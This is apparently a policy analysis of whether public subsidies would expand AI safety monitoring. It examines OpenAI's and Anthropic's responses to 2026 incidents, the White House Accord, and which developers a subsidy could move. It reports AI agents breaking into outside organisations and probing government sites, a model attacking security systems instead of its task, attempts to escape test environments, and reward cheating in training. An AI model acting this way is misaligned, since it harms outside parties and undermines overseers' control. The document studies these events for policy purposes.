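| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | The company had joined the stock market | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

If a government had introduced a monitoring subsidy in July 2026, it would have seen monitoring expand at both companies within weeks. A before-and-after evaluation would have attributed the whole expansion to the subsidy. Comparing companies would hardly have helped separate the subsidy's effect from that of the incidents, because every leading developer learned about the same incidents at about the same time.

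### OpenAI's incident and OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI attributes what it did that summer to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's written rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

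The two events were only weeks apart, so we cannot judge from the dates alone how much each one mattered. But OpenAI's account links certain steps to each. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the monitoring requirement, which had covered only training and evaluation, to everything Astra did with tools. If OpenAI describes its reasons accurately, the break-in caused the emergency stop and the Critical threshold caused the extra monitoring.

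OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A 25% tax credit would have refunded about $5 of the extra $20 spent on every $100 of monitored computing. OpenAI paid the full cost without a subsidy and accepted delays to its research. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety, though OpenAI's own August post gives no staff numbers.

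The threshold also affected the finished product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen protections. In jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test in which a model could attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra in none.

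These are the company's own tests, and OpenAI would have made some of the improvements for any new model. Safety concerns also continued. In September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI then halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

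A threshold that a company sets for itself is an unreliable incentive because the company can change it. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

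### Anthropic's changes before and after July

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a large movement of staff that began in April, before the incidents of July came to light. It was the largest such movement in the report. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company was becoming a more attractive target and that its growing use of AI agents had outpaced its monitoring. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer, also before the incidents came to light.

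Anthropic had also begun to repair its training before July. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and it sometimes learns to win the reward without doing the task. Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In February it discarded three days of training after one model learned to cheat in this way. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, such as rewards that a model could cheat and tasks that did not work.

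Other changes clearly followed the incidents. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to examine its own records, and it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. It then paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused internal ones too. It built a detector that stops any model that tries to escape a test environment, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It later added tests for the same kind of behaviour to its pre-release checks.

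Anthropic might never have found those incidents without a competitor's disclosure. U.S. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest one dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. One developer's report of an incident may therefore change what its rivals do for less money than a subsidy could, which is a reason to make prompt reporting a condition of public funding.

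It is harder to explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to research more capable ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

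The delay came after four months of incidents across the industry and criticism from Congress, and 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, though Amodei may be right that no single event caused it. A newly listed company has reason to reassure investors that it controls its models and to describe its decisions favourably. The delay is also only partial, because smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

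### Laws and customers

Some legal duties were in force before the summer of 2026. The European Union's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited these laws as a reason for the changes it announced in August 2026.

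OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents. This suggests the law had not clearly required the monitoring that OpenAI had already introduced. The law may still have made OpenAI take the Critical level more seriously, because developers must now publish a framework and follow it, and so can no longer treat their thresholds as just statements of intent.

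There is less evidence that customers asked for the new safeguards, and the companies' August posts do not mention such requests. Customers presumably want an agent that won't break into other people's computers on their behalf. They also dislike interruptions, and OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Customer demand could therefore support monitoring that catches an agent's mistakes while discouraging filters that refuse too much.

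### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, offers developers no money. The one-page accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company is to control and monitor its models, especially for dangers in computer security, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

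Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, which leaves the same conflict of interest as the California and Illinois laws. The companies did agree to meet regularly and develop shared standards.

The companies set deadlines in December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

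OpenAI and Anthropic had already expanded their monitoring when they signed the accord, so that expansion cannot be attributed to it. The accord may have changed the timing of outside audits. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor from January 2028, so a company that hires one by the end of 2026 does so about a year early. If the audits are thorough, the accord has added a year of scrutiny at almost no public cost. However, a company that misses the 2026 date faces no penalty, and some signatories might have hired auditors anyway after the events of that summer.

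### Which developers a subsidy could still move

A subsidy is least likely to change what the richest developers do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, so a $10 million tax credit would equal about 0.01% of that. These companies hold back on safety mainly because they fear losing ground to competitors. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to bind all developers.

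Rich organisations can still respond to payments. Adler-Milstein said in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that the incentives "really moved the needle on for-profit hospitals". But those hospitals received millions of dollars towards a purchase that cost roughly as much. In Gan's model, a laboratory with $100 billion at stake would want about $2.7 billion for each month of delay, or nearly $4 billion for six weeks. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without payment, so either such a delay costs much less than the model implies or the company had strong reasons that the model leaves out. Either way, a modest subsidy would have added little.

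Subsidies could do more for smaller developers, who face much the same fixed costs of safety training with far less revenue. In Howell's study, energy grants helped most where firms were short of cash. A scheme for small developers would have to provide cash or computing power rather than tax breaks, because many of them owe no tax. It would probably produce more additional safeguards per dollar than a scheme for leading developers, though each safeguard would protect fewer users. Small developers' models are also less dangerous today, but they become more dangerous as they catch up.

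Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have the most room for improvement. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. If it ran none, almost all the testing funded by a payment would not have happened without it.

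Subsidies are difficult to extend to foreign developers of open-weight models. An American tax credit is worth nothing to a company that pays no American tax, and few legislators would vote to subsidize DeepSeek. The money would be better spent on tests before release than on filters, which users can leave out. But testing helps only if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails, since nobody can recall it after release. A government could offer free testing and hope that the developer acts on the results, or it could buy open-weight models for its own departments only from developers that had them tested.

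Subsidies could also go to the specialist firms that test models. Anthropic's three incidents and a similar one at Meta happened in environments run by outside testers, where a mistake had left the internet accessible. Anthropic now asks testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate the test environment, check it before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. A start-up may find this expensive. But if Anthropic makes these practices a condition of access, testers will have to adopt them anyway, and a subsidy would mainly keep small firms from leaving the market.

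Businesses that build products on other companies' models are the group most like the hospitals. There are thousands of them, many have modest budgets, and an agent they set up carelessly can do damage. They already have a reason to prevent errors that annoy their customers, so a subsidy should focus on preventing harm to outsiders, for example by paying for monitoring that stops an agent from entering other people's systems.

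There are also enough of these companies to measure how much adoption a subsidy causes. A government could choose 100 applicants by lottery to receive $100,000 each if they run such monitoring, and make another 100 wait a year. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second run it during that year, the subsidy has produced 40 extra adopters for $7 million, or $175,000 each. The evaluator could use the monitoring logs to check how much of each company's activity was covered. A lottery among the six companies that signed the accord would put only three in each group, too few to separate the effect of the money from that of other events that year.
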